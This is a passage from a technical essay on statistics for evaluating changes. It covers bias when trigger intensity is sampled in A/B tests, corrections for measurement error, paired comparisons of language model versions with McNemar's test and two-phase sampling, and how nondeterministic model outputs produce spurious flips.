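| 0.1% of every product's views | 0.001 | none | 98% | about 9,000 |
| 10% of the views of 1% of products | 0.1 | 100-fold | 31% | 81 |
| All views of 0.1% of products | 1 | 1,000-fold | none | 1 |

The last three patterns all have an overall trigger rate of 0.1%, but the loss ranges from none to nearly total. Sampling adds no noise when each product triggers on either all of its views or none of them, because a single view is enough to tell which. If every product instead triggers on 0.1% of its views, 20 views provide almost no information about any of them.

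The loss is greatest when triggers are spread evenly, but in that case even full knowledge of trigger intensity gives no gain in precision, and an analyst who knew this could simply compare the two groups. The loss is more of a problem in practice when triggers are concentrated in 1% of products. Full knowledge would then reduce the variance 100-fold, which makes the method attractive, but a sample of 20 views per product misses almost a third of the effect.

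To limit the loss to 10%, the analyst needs m = 9/κ − 9 sampled views per product. The loss depends on the number of views sampled, not the percentage. According to the paper's abstract, the bias effectively vanished in a simulation that sampled no more than 0.1% of observations. A 0.1% sample is 1,000 views for a product with a million views, but only five for a product with 5,000.

Adding more products doesn't help either, because it narrows the confidence interval without moving the estimate closer to the true value. *Automatic Inference for Value-Added Regressions* (Xie, 2025) analyses this problem in studies that relate teachers' measured effect on test scores to their students' later outcomes. At the size of one North Carolina data set (5,266 teachers with an average of about 74 students each), Xie finds that noise in the teacher measurements matters about as much as the regression's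 ordinary sampling error. Without a correction, a 95% confidence interval would contain the true value less than 95% of the time.

### Why the published bound is uninformative for rare triggers

Das, Lee and Sinha prove that the estimate falls short of the true overall effect by less than

β₂ / (m − 1)

The bound is correct, but it is too loose to show that a modest sample is enough when triggers are rare. With 20 views per product, the error is less than 5.3% of β₂, the effect on a triggered view. The quantity of interest is the overall effect, which can be far smaller. At a trigger rate of 0.1%, the overall effect is 0.1% of β₂, so the bound allows an error 53 times as large as the effect, and an analyst who ignored the data and always reported zero would satisfy it.

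The proof simplifies the exact expression by dropping terms, including E[r] in the denominator. E[r] is small compared with the remaining term, (m − 1) E[r²], when triggers are common or concentrated. But if every product triggers on 0.1% of views and m is 20, E[r] is 0.001 and the remaining term is 0.000019, so the simplification drops nearly all of the denominator.

Das, Lee and Sinha also describe the bias as inversely proportional to the number of sampled views, m. This is true of the bound, but of the bias itself only when m is large compared with 1/κ. If every product triggers on 0.1% of views, doubling the sample from 20 to 40 views reduces the loss only from 98% to 96%.

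Dividing the bound by the overall effect makes it more useful and gives 1/((m − 1) E[r]). At a trigger rate of 0.1%, guaranteeing a loss below 10% then takes about 10,000 views per product. The exact formula gives a similar number, 9,000, when triggers are spread evenly, but a far smaller one when they are concentrated.

### The simulation and the field data

Das, Lee and Sinha simulated an experiment with 2,000 products, some with as many as a million views. The bias became very small once they sampled more than about 20 views per product. They caution that this threshold will depend on the noise in the outcome and the true treatment effect. Both affect how easy the bias is to notice, but the bias as a share of the effect depends only on m and κ. The threshold of 20 is therefore specific to the trigger intensities in that simulation, and an experiment with rarer or more evenly spread triggers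 could need thousands of views.

They also used the method on a retailer's A/B testing platform. Over five months they collected data from 37 experiments that tested 92 treatments. The analysts checked between 10 and 70 views per product. According to the formula, a sample of 10 keeps the loss below 10% only if κ is at least 0.47, and a sample of 70 only if κ is at least 0.11. The paper does not report how trigger intensity varied among the products.

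| | Baseline | Sampled trigger intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Average standard error | 0.178 | 0.113 |
| Treatments significant at the 90% level | 27 | 39 |
| Treatments significant at the 95% level | 21 | 31 |

The standard error fell by 36.48%. The text also reports a 44.44% rise in the number of treatments significant at the 95% level, but that figure matches the rise from 27 to 39 in the table's 90% row. At the 95% level, the number rose from 21 to 31, an increase of 48%.

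The size of the improvement is somewhat uncertain. The 2025 workshop abstract of *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* reports 38% less variance than CUPED, which adjusts for users' earlier behaviour. That makes the standard error only about 21% smaller. But the first version of the paper, which gives the 36.48% figure, describes a baseline that already included adjustments of this kind.

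A smaller standard error is also weak evidence of a better estimate, because attenuation shrinks the standard error along with the effect. If every product triggers on 0.1% of its views, a sample of 20 reduces the standard error by about 86% without adding any useful information. It also reduces the estimated effect by 98%, so a real effect becomes harder to detect.

The increase in significant results, from 21 to 31, is more convincing. Attenuation makes real effects less likely to reach significance and leaves a zero effect at zero, so it should not produce extra false positives. The increase suggests that triggers on this platform were concentrated enough for the method to help.

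The evidence that the estimates were unbiased is much weaker. Das, Lee and Sinha compared the two sets of estimates with a paired t-test, got a p-value of 0.4, and concluded that they could reject the idea that the methods gave different results. That result means only that the test did not detect a difference. The test was also badly suited to finding attenuation, which lowers positive effects and raises negative ones. When the data include both, these changes can cancel out and leave the average difference close to zero.

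They also report that the two methods' 95% confidence intervals overlapped for 91 of the 92 treatments. But only 21 treatments were significant, so the other 71 baseline intervals must have included zero. These would have overlapped with the new intervals even if the sampling method had always estimated zero.

The estimates had the same sign for 70 treatments and opposite signs for 22. Many of the 22 may have had almost no effect, in which case the sign is mostly due to chance, but the paper does not give their effect sizes. A company that launches every treatment with a positive estimate would have decided differently on almost a quarter of them depending on which estimate it used.

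### Correcting for the sampling noise

Because the analyst chooses the sample at random, the variance of the noise is known and can be subtracted. The attenuation comes from the denominator of the regression formula, where the average of r′² is too large. An unbiased estimate of the noise in one product's r′² is r′(1 − r′)/(m − 1), so the corrected denominator is

average of [r′² − r′(1 − r′)/(m − 1)]

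On average, the corrected estimate equals the average of r². If the analyst checks 20 views of a product and finds 6 triggered, r′ is 0.3 and r′² is 0.09. Subtracting the correction of 0.21/19, or about 0.011, leaves 0.079. With thousands of such products, the correction is small and reliable.

Rare triggers are harder. If k of a product's m sampled views are triggered, the expression in brackets simplifies to

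k(k − 1) / (m(m − 1))

This is the share of all pairs of sampled views in which both views are triggered. A product with one or no triggered views in its sample contributes nothing. An analyst needs at least two triggered views from the same product to learn whether triggers are concentrated there.

If 2,000 products each trigger on 0.1% of views and an analyst samples 20 views of each, the expected number of products with two or more triggered views is 0.4. In about 69% of such experiments there would be none, so the denominator would be zero and the analyst would have no estimate. If exactly one product had two triggered views, the denominator would be 2.6 times too large, and the estimate would miss more than 60% of the effect even with a perfect numerator.

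The correction becomes worthwhile at a much smaller sample size than the one at which it becomes unnecessary. With 1,000 views from each of the 2,000 products, the uncorrected estimate would still lose half of the effect, while the corrected denominator would be right on average, with a standard error of about 5%. Without the correction, the analyst would need 9,000 views per product to reduce the loss to 10%.

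The instability is a general property of such corrections. Tsukuma (2018), in *Estimation in a simple linear regression model with measurement error*, considers the equivalent correction for normally distributed noise. The corrected slope approaches the true one as the number of units grows, but in any finite sample it has no finite mean or variance, because the denominator can come arbitrarily close to zero and produce extreme estimates too often.

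Tsukuma studies an alternative that corrects only part of the bias. If the share lost is x, the full correction multiplies the estimate by 1/(1 − x), which equals 1 + x + x² + x³ + …. Using only the first few terms avoids dividing by a number near zero. With a loss of 10%, multiplying by 1 + x reduces the remaining loss to about 1%. But with a loss of 98%, reducing it to 10% would take more than 100 terms, so a partial correction is useful mainly when the bias is modest.

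Xie discusses other forms of the correction, including for measurements that are averages of yes-or-no results, as r′ is. The analyst can multiply all the noisy measurements by a common factor before running the regression, or split each unit's measurements into two halves with independent errors and use one half to correct for the noise in the other. For trigger intensity, splitting does not solve the problem of rare triggers, because a product then contributes to the denominator only if both halves contain a triggered view.

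A study of wages shows how these corrections behave when the right answer is approximately known. Aydemir and Borjas (2011), in *Attenuation Bias in Measuring the Wage Impact of Immigration*, examined how the wages of Canadian-born men varied with the share of immigrants among workers of similar education and experience. Census files with about 30,000 people in the average group gave a coefficient of −0.507. They then drew 500 random samples at each of several smaller sizes and repeated the regression on each. The correction in the table uses the known sampling error of a share.

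| People per group | Average uncorrected coefficient | Average corrected coefficient | Standard deviation of corrected coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,001 | −0.468 | −0.531 | 0.064 |
| 3,427 | −0.403 | −0.524 | 0.132 |
| 1,400 | −0.342 | −0.638 | 0.241 |
| 140 | −0.076 | 1.174 | 15.647 |
| 14 | −0.011 | 0.044 | 1.652 |

The uncorrected coefficient shrank towards zero as the samples became smaller, mainly because of error in the estimated immigrant share. When Aydemir and Borjas kept the small samples but took the share from the full files, most of the shrinkage disappeared. With 140 people per group, the average coefficient was −0.466 instead of −0.076.

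The correction worked for large groups, but with 140 people per group its results varied wildly and had the wrong sign on average. Splitting the samples in half also failed at this size. Aydemir and Borjas concluded that all the corrections they tried needed about 1,000 people per group.

In this study, 140 people are too few to estimate an immigrant share that averages 19%, because the regression also adjusts for education, experience and year. These explain about 97% of the differences in the share between groups, so the sampling noise has to be small compared with the remaining 3%. The threshold of 1,000 is therefore specific to this study. For trigger intensity, the necessary sample depends on how often the same product triggers twice.

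### Products, users and single inputs

The same bias could arise when an AI developer A/B tests a new version of a model. Suppose the developer gives the new version to half of its users, records how satisfied each user is, and checks 20 of each user's requests for differences between the two versions' answers. If the versions differ on 1 in 1,000 of every user's requests, the regression would underestimate the effect by 98%. If they differ only on questions about an unusual programming language, and a few users ask almost only about that language, the regression would capture most of the effect.

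The bias arises because the outcome covers all of a user's requests while the check covers only a few. It disappears if the developer measures the outcome on only the checked requests and treats each request as a separate unit, because a single request is either triggered or not, which makes κ equal to 1.

In an ordinary A/B test, checking only a random sample of requests would discard most of the data. With 2,000 users, 20 checked requests per user and a trigger rate of 0.1%, only about 40 triggered requests would remain, and each would show the outcome under only one version. A developer who can run both versions on the same request gets both outcomes for each triggered request.

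## What changes when both versions can answer the same input?

An A/B test shows how each user responds to only one variant, but a developer with two versions of a model can send the same input to both. If a grader can tell from an answer whether it is a failure, the developer observes both potential outcomes, and therefore the change on that input. The developer still has to estimate the average change over more inputs than anyone can run, which is an ordinary problem in survey sampling.

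Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that a language model can answer the same question many times independently, whereas people cannot completely forget their earlier thoughts and doctors cannot undo a treatment. *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators* (2024) uses this property of language models to create data for testing causal inference methods in which both potential outcomes are known.

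The advantage depends on which outcome the developer measures. The retailer in *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* could also run both ranking models on the same page view, but it measured the customer's response, and each customer saw only one order of pictures. An AI developer who wants to know whether users are satisfied, or whether they come back, still needs an A/B test for the same reason.

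### The average paired difference

Suppose a developer draws one million inputs at random from its traffic and runs both versions on each. The trigger check finds different answers on 2,000 of them, a trigger rate of 0.2%. The developer picks 400 of these pairs at random and grades both answers in each. Of the 400 pairs, 120 (30%) are negative flips and 40 (10%) are positive flips. In the other 240, the answers differ but get the same grade.

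For each input, let d be 1 for a negative flip, −1 for a positive flip and 0 otherwise. The average of d over all traffic is the overall effect, Δ. The average over the 400 graded pairs is an estimate of the triggered effect:

δ = 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20

Multiplying by the trigger rate gives Δ = 0.002 × 0.20 = 0.0004, or 400 additional failures per million requests.

If the developer grades every triggered pair, the estimate is the average of d in a random sample, which is unbiased at any sample size. A sample of one input gives an estimate of −1, 0 or 1, which is useless by itself, but the average of these estimates over many repetitions would approach Δ.

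Grading only some of the triggered pairs doesn't change this. For any million inputs the developer draws, grading a random 400 of the 2,000 triggered pairs gives, on average, the same result as grading them all. Jerzy Neyman proved the general theorem in 1938, and Kono (1950) restates it in *Note on the double sampling method*.

The attenuation in the retailer's regression does not occur here, because each difference belongs to an input that the developer has checked and the estimate has no noisy denominator. In the worst case described earlier, 2,000 products each triggered on 0.1% of views, and a regression based on 20 checked views per product recovered only 2% of the effect. If an auditor could grade both outputs for those 40,000 views and the flip rates were the same as above, the true effect would be 0.0002 and the standard error of the estimate about 0.0001. The estimate would be imprecise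 but right on average, and a larger sample would make it more precise.

### How much precision pairing adds

Running both versions on the same inputs also makes the comparison more precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formulas for two models, A and B, that each answer n questions. If the models answer separate random samples, the variance of the difference between their average scores is

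[Var(A) + Var(B)] / n

If they answer the same questions, it is

[Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)] / n

The covariance between the two models' scores is positive when the models tend to fail on the same questions. If each model gets a separate sample, one may happen to get more of the hard questions, which adds noise to the comparison. Giving both models the same questions removes this noise.

When each answer simply passes or fails, the paired variance depends almost entirely on how often the grades differ. If both versions fail on a share f of inputs and their grades differ on a share g, pairing divides the variance by about

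2f(1 − f) / g

Pairing therefore helps most when the versions are nearly the same. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks the paired variance was about equal to the variance of one model's score, or half the unpaired variance. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing reduces the standard error of a typical comparison from about 6 percentage points to 4.

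Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) studied more similar models in *When LLMs get significantly worse* to find out whether techniques that make a language model cheaper to run also make it less accurate. For a model with 50% accuracy whose grades change on 10% of questions, the formula shows that pairing reduces the variance fivefold, so an analyst who ignored the pairing would overstate the standard error about 2.2-fold. In the audit of one million inputs, grades change on only 0.08% of them, so with a failure rate of 5%, pairing reduces the variance about 119-fold.

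A test by Kübler and colleagues shows how much pairing can reduce the standard error. They stored some of the intermediate results of Llama-3.1 8B, an open model, at lower numerical precision and ran it on 25,282 benchmark questions. Accuracy fell by 0.79 percentage points. The paired standard error was 0.19 points, so the drop was more than four standard errors. Treating the two scores as independent would have given a standard error of about 0.44 points, making the drop less than two standard errors.

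Kübler and colleagues also report that their method can confidently detect a drop of 0.3 points, but the evidence for this is weaker. In their example, a larger Llama model's accuracy fell by 0.29 points, and their three ways of combining results across benchmarks gave p-values of 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076.

A developer can compare several candidate versions on the same set of questions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's formulas to any number of models. Making more comparisons increases the probability that at least one will appear significant by chance, so the analyst has to set a stricter threshold for significance. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for such analyses, applies a correction of this kind to a public ranking of models and finds that a third of the gaps between adjacent models are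 not significant.

### McNemar's test

A pair with two passes or two failures gives no information about which version is better. The statistician Quinn McNemar based a test on this in 1947. If the new version is neither better nor worse overall, a flip is equally likely to be negative or positive, like the toss of a fair coin. With b negative flips and c positive flips, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

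For the audit, this is (120 − 40)² / 160 = 40. If the versions were equally good, a value this large would occur by chance in about one in four billion audits. The calculation does not use the other 999,840 inputs.

Discarding the pairs that agree loses no evidence about the direction of the change. Kübler and colleagues show that removing them makes the average difference larger and the sample smaller, and that these effects cancel exactly, leaving the signal-to-noise ratio the same.

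Sampling only the inputs on which the versions' answers differ works only if identical answers always have identical outcomes. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) compared classifiers in 108 settings. In every setting, the correct labels for the cases on which the classifiers disagreed were enough to determine which was most accurate, but not enough for a measure that also accounts for each classifier's confidence, because two classifiers can make the same mistake with different confidence. Similarly, a developer who cares about response time cannot assume that nothing has changed when both versions give the same answer.

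McNemar's test has several versions, and the choice matters when flips are few. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give the example of 21 children whose airways doctors tested before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven children developed over-reactive airways and one recovered. For these counts, the statistic above is 4.5, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.034. The exact test, which calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly, gives 0.070.

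Fagerland and colleagues examined 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs and no true difference. At the 5% level, the exact test raised a false alarm only 2% of the time on average, so it is too cautious and misses real effects. The simple statistic's false alarm rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, though never by much. They recommend a compromise, the mid-p test, which subtracts half the probability of the observed result from the exact one-sided p-value and then doubles it. Its false alarm rate never exceeded 5%, and it gives a p-value of 0.039 for the children. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided exact test, which is a cautious choice for an audit that finds only a few flips. With 160 flips, every version of the test leads to the same conclusion.

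McNemar's test does not measure the size of a regression across all traffic. The developer would get the same 120 and 40 flips from 400 graded pairs if the trigger rate were 20% instead of 0.2%, but the overall effect would be a hundred times as large. To estimate the overall effect, the developer needs the trigger rate from the full sample.

### Grading only some of the triggered pairs

The audit uses two-phase sampling, which takes an easy measurement on a large sample and a more demanding one on a smaller part of it. Ekman (2026), in *CPU Simulation Using Two-Phase Stratified Sampling*, uses the method to predict how fast a new processor will run a program. Simulating an entire program takes too long, so Ekman simulates a large random sample of short segments on an existing design, groups the segments that behave alike, and then simulates one segment from each group on the new designs.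 With 20 segments per program, the largest error was 3%, compared with up to 60% for the standard method of choosing segments.

Neyman also calculated how to divide the expensive measurements among the groups. A group should get more of them if it is larger or if the outcome varies more within it. Both versions give the same answer to every untriggered input, so d is always zero in that group and, by this rule, none of its inputs should be graded.

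If the developer checks n inputs and grades k of the triggered pairs, the variance of the estimated overall effect is

[pσ² + p(1 − p)δ²] / n + p²σ² (1/k − 1/(np))

Here σ² is the variance of d among triggered inputs, which in the audit is 0.30 + 0.10 − 0.20² = 0.36. The formula has three parts:

- pσ²/n arises because triggered inputs differ in what happens to their grades.
- p(1 − p)δ²/n arises because the number of triggered inputs in the sample depends on chance.
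- p²σ²(1/k − 1/(np)) is the price of grading only k of the np triggered pairs. It is zero if the developer grades them all.

With the audit's numbers, the first two parts add up to 0.80 × 10⁻⁹ and the last is 2.88 × 10⁻⁹. The total is 3.68 × 10⁻⁹, so the standard error, which is its square root, is about 0.00006. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 280 to 520 additional failures per million requests.

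Two of the terms cancel, which leaves a simpler expression:

p(1 − p)δ²/n + p²σ²/k

Ekman's general formula gives the same result when one group has no variation and an average of zero. The first term comes from uncertainty in the trigger rate and the second from uncertainty in the triggered effect. In the audit, the second term accounts for 98% of the variance. With 2,000 triggered inputs, the standard error of the trigger rate is about 2% of its value, while with 400 graded pairs, the standard error of the triggered effect is 15% of its value.

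The table compares the audit with other plans. Standard errors are in failures per million requests, and the true effect is 400.

| Plan | Outputs generated | Outputs graded | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate samples, 1 million inputs per version | 2 million | 2 million | 309 |
| Same 1 million inputs, all triggered pairs graded | 2 million | 4,000 | 28 |
| Same 1 million inputs, 400 triggered pairs graded | 2 million | 800 | 61 |
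| Same 200,000 inputs, all triggered pairs graded | 400,000 | about 800 | 63 |
| Separate samples, 26 million inputs per version | 52 million | 52 million | 61 |

With separate samples and a failure rate of 5%, the developer would need about 26 million graded outputs from each version to match the audit's precision. The earlier figure of 4.7 million was for an 80% chance of detecting the rise at all, which requires much less precision.

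A developer who can grade only 400 pairs gains almost nothing by checking one million inputs instead of 200,000. For a fixed budget, the variance formula implies that the developer should grade every triggered pair unless grading one costs more than about 4,500 times as much as running and checking an input. Grading only one triggered pair in five, as in the audit, would be the best use of that budget only if grading cost more than 100,000 times as much. Grading a subset also makes sense if the developer has already run the million inputs for another reason, or wants to look at a first batch of grades before grading more.

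### Inputs from the same user or conversation

The variance formula assumes that the developer draws inputs one at a time from all the traffic. It is often easier to draw whole conversations or all the requests from a sample of users. Requests from the same user tend to resemble each other, so if the new version fails on one, it will probably fail on others. A hundred requests from one user therefore provide less information than a hundred from different users.

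Suppose the developer draws users instead of inputs and again gets a million inputs, of which 2,000 are triggered. Suppose also that half of the variation in d among triggered inputs comes from differences between users. The standard error then depends on how many users sent the triggered inputs:

| Users with triggered inputs | Triggered inputs per user | Standard error (failures per million) |
|---|---|---|
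| 2,000 | 1 | 61 |
| 200 | 10 | 87 |
| 20 | 100 | 217 |

With 20 users, the effect of 400 is less than two standard errors, and the audit is only about as informative as one with 78,000 independent inputs and 31 graded pairs. Grading all 2,000 triggered pairs would lower the standard error only from 217 to 211, because the results would still depend on the same 20 people, so the developer needs a sample with more users.

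Miller found a large effect of this kind in DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error of a model's score was 1.34 points when Miller allowed for questions sharing a passage, and 0.44 when he treated them as independent. The 9,622 questions therefore gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. These figures are for a single model's score, and the effect on the difference between two versions could be larger or smaller.

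For paired differences, Miller's correction adds up the deviations from the average within each group before squaring them:

standard error = (1/n) × √[sum over groups of (sum of (d − average d) within the group)²]

If the differences within a group usually have the same sign, their sum is large and the standard error rises. When a developer grades only some of the triggered pairs, the calculation also has to include the uncertainty from that second phase of sampling. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles groups differently. It gives the models several paraphrases of each question, then estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases.

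A developer who draws individual inputs at random from last month's traffic does not need this correction to estimate the effect on that traffic, even if a few users sent most of the triggered inputs. But those users may send different requests next month, or none at all, so the number of users does matter for predicting the effect on future traffic.

### What the audit requires and who can do it

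The calculation assumes that the trigger check misses no flips. It also treats each version as having one answer to each input, although a language model's answers can vary by chance.

The developer has to sample the inputs at random from the traffic they care about. Kübler and colleagues recommend shortening tests by removing questions that are unlikely to flip. They ran the original model ten times on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with 12,032 questions, and found 5,604 questions on which its grade never changed. Removing these cut the benchmark by almost half and kept 86% of the flips in one compressed model and 89% in another. This is a sensible way to test whether a model has become worse, but it would bias an estimate of the overall effect, because any flips on the removed questions would count as zero. The removed questions also include those that the old version always answers correctly, where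 users are especially likely to notice a new failure.

Finally, someone has to be able to run both versions. A model's developer can do this before release and usually has the traffic too, subject to its privacy rules. A company that buys access to a model can compare versions on its own requests while the developer offers both. If it has stored the old version's answers, it only needs to run the new one.

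Anyone can run both versions of a model whose weights are public. For *Beyond the Mean* (2026), Cacioli, an independent researcher, compared two pairs of small models on 2,000 exam questions using a single graphics card. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. Across ten answers to each question, the newer model was reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. The average mostly hid these changes, but the percentages apply to exam questions and not to what people ask these models in practice. Outside researchers rarely have a random sample of a service's traffic. To audit a closed model for its users as a whole, they would need the developer to provide the inputs, as well as access to the old version if the developer has already withdrawn it.

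## What counts as a difference when a model's answers vary by chance?

A ranking model given the same data always puts the pictures in the same order, so if two ranking models produce different orders, they must differ on that input. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a developer who gets different answers from the old and new versions can't tell from that pair alone whether the update caused the difference.

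### Why one version gives different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so repeated runs on the same input should give identical answers.

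In practice, a model's answers to the same prompt often differ even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes asking a Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times, so two answers picked at random would match less than 8% of the time. All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

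Rounding can make a model's answers to the same input vary. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny change can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that choice. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that such differences can lead to different chains of thought and affect accuracy in models that reason at length before answering.

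A developer who controls the servers can remove this variation. Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers with software that always adds numbers in the same order. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that such software causes an average slowdown of about 34%. The LMSYS software can also reproduce the random choices made at higher temperatures by starting from the same seed.

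Fixing the random seed does not make two versions comparable because, as Wang points out, it makes answers repeatable only for exactly the same model. An update changes the probabilities slightly everywhere, so the same random numbers can lead to different text even where the new version is no better or worse.

The variation also affects whether a model succeeds. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 software tasks. Across 12 set-ups, an agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the difference. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on average. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% of them at least once but only 15.5% every time, so it both succeeded and failed on 37% of the tasks.

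### Four possible definitions

| Two answers count as different if | Two runs of one unchanged version | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| their text differs | almost always differ, if answers are long | the developer has to grade nearly every pair |
| their meaning differs | sometimes differ | the check can miss failures of format or wording |
| their grades differ | differ if the version sometimes fails | the developer has to grade every pair |
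| the versions' probabilities of failure differ | never differ | estimating a probability takes many answers per input |

Comparing text is safe but saves almost no work. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends that regression tests check for breached constraints, such as new factual errors or weakened refusals, rather than require identical text.

Comparing meaning is more practical for factual questions, because "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both correct. But some answers fail because of their wording or formatting. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested OpenAI models on IFBench, a benchmark of precise instructions about the form of an answer. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rate fell by 3.9 points under strict grading, but by only 0.04 points when the grader ignored surface formatting. A trigger check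 that ignored formatting would have missed almost the whole regression, which would matter to a company whose software parses the answers.

Comparing grades measures what the developer cares about, but it requires grading every answer, which the trigger check was supposed to avoid. It is feasible when the grader is a program that takes almost no compute to run.

Only the definition based on a difference in the probability of failure fits the original question. Let q_old and q_new be the probabilities that the old and new versions fail on a given input. The effect of the update on that input is q_new − q_old, and the input is triggered if this is not zero. A developer can't determine these probabilities from a single pair of answers, so the other three definitions are best seen as checks that can be applied to one pair.

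### Flips that occur when nothing has changed

Suppose both versions succeed on an input 90% of the time, and their answers are independent. The old version passes and the new one fails with probability 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. The reverse is equally likely. So 18% of pairs of answers get different grades, and 9% look like negative flips, even though the update didn't change the success rate.

In general,

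chance of a negative flip = (1 − q_old) × q_new

chance of a positive flip = q_old × (1 − q_new)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves q_new − q_old, which is the effect on that input. Chance flips in the two directions cancel on average, so the net difference remains an unbiased estimate of the overall effect. They don't cancel in the negative-flip rate, because it counts flips in only one direction. If 1,000 inputs all behaved like the example, the developer would find about 90 negative flips, and on a second try the new version would pass about 81 of them.

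Chance flips also make the net difference less precise. Without chance flips, the earlier audit of a million inputs had a standard error of 28 failures per million when every triggered pair was graded. Now suppose that on one input in ten, both versions fail 10% of the time by chance. This adds 18,000 meaningless flips to the 800 real ones and raises the standard error to about 137, so the true effect of 400 is just under three standard errors. A standard error of 137 is still better than the 309 from separate samples, but pairing loses much of its benefit because it can't remove the noise in each version's answers.

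Averaging several answers to each question reduces this noise. On the HumanEval programming problems, Wang found that averaging cuts the standard error of a typical paired comparison from 4 percentage points to between 1 and 2. If the set of questions is fixed, averaging is the only way to get this gain. A developer who has plenty of user traffic but can generate only a fixed number of answers does better to draw new inputs than to repeat old ones, because each new input reduces both kinds of noise.

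### Comparing the old version with itself

Engineers faced the same difficulty with ordinary software. A web service may include the time or a random number in its response, so two copies of the same code can give different responses to one request. Twitter's *Diffy* (2015), a testing tool, sends every request to the new code and to two copies of the old code. If the new code's responses differ from the old code's about as often as the two old copies' responses differ from each other, the tool ignores the difference.

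For language models, the developer runs the old version twice and counts the apparent negative flips between the two runs. In the example above, this baseline is 9% of inputs. Comparing the old version with the new one also gives 9%, so there is no sign of a change. If the new version's failure probability were 30%, the comparison would give 27%, 18 points above the baseline.

Repeating a run can show that an apparent effect may be due to chance. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) examines whether reordering the options in a multiple-choice question changes a model's answer. For the closed models tested, reordering changed the answer about as often as asking the question again in the same order. The effect of reordering was clearly larger for only one model, GPT-6 Luna.

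The developer has to measure the baseline for each model, because some models are much more consistent than others. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), the number of flips between two runs of the same model ranged from 0 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 32 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Two runs aren't enough to distinguish an inconsistent model from a temporary server fault, according to the paper. Sending each request to all three copies at about the same time, as Twitter did, reduces this risk.

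Subtracting the baseline does not solve the problem of cancellation, however. Suppose the failure probability rises from 10% to 20% on half of all inputs and falls from 20% to 10% on the other half. The average failure rate is unchanged. Negative flips occur on 13% of inputs between the two versions and on 12.5% between two runs of the old version. Subtracting the baseline therefore leaves only half a percentage point, even though the failure probability changed on every input.

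Running the new version twice as well gives a better test. For any input,

disagreement between versions − average disagreement within each version = (q_new − q_old)²

where disagreement is the chance that two answers get different grades. The right-hand side can't be negative, so improvements on some inputs can't hide regressions on others. In the example, the versions disagree with each other on 26% of inputs and with themselves on 25%, and the remaining 1% is the square of the 10-point change. But squaring makes small changes very small, so the test needs a lot of data, and it does not show which changes are for the worse.

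Another option is to count only consistent differences. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026), a study of question-answering systems whose document collections change, obtains two answers under each condition. It defines a "repeat-stable semantic flip" as a case where the answers agree in meaning within each condition but never across conditions. Applied to grades, this rule would reduce the spurious negative flips in the 90% example from 9% to 0.8%, but it would miss most moderate regressions. An input whose failure probability had risen from 10% to 30% would count as a negative flip only 7% of the time.

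### The trap in rerunning only the flagged inputs

Since many flips are due to chance, a developer may want to check them by generating new answers for the flagged inputs. This is a good way to find which inputs have really become worse, but it badly underestimates the overall effect unless the developer also checks some unflagged inputs.

Suppose the old version always answers 1,000 inputs correctly, while the new version gets each of them wrong 10% of the time. The trigger check compares one answer from each version for each input and flags about 100 inputs. If the developer grades those same answers, all of them are negative flips, and the estimated rise in the failure rate is about 100 in 1,000, which matches the true rise of 10 percentage points.

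Now suppose the developer discards those answers and generates new ones for the 100 flagged inputs. The new version fails on about 10 of them, giving an estimate of 10 in 1,000. The estimate misses nine-tenths of the regression because it counts the effect on the 900 unflagged inputs as zero, although they were just as likely to fail on a second try.

The developer can avoid the error by grading the same pair of answers that the trigger check compared. Another way is to generate fresh answers for all the flagged inputs and a random sample of the unflagged ones, and give the sampled inputs more weight. If the sample contains 90 of the 900 unflagged inputs, each counts as 10 inputs, so the roughly 9 that fail represent about 90 failures. Adding the 10 failures among the flagged inputs gives the correct total of about 100.

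A similar bias can affect a permanent set of regression tests. If a team selects inputs that the old version once answered correctly, an unchanged version that succeeds 90% of the time will seem to have got worse on 10% of them. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends including past failures. These can produce the opposite error, because some of them happened by chance and those inputs will pass next time even if the model hasn't improved. Running both versions again on the whole set removes the bias from the comparison.

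### Measuring change on individual inputs

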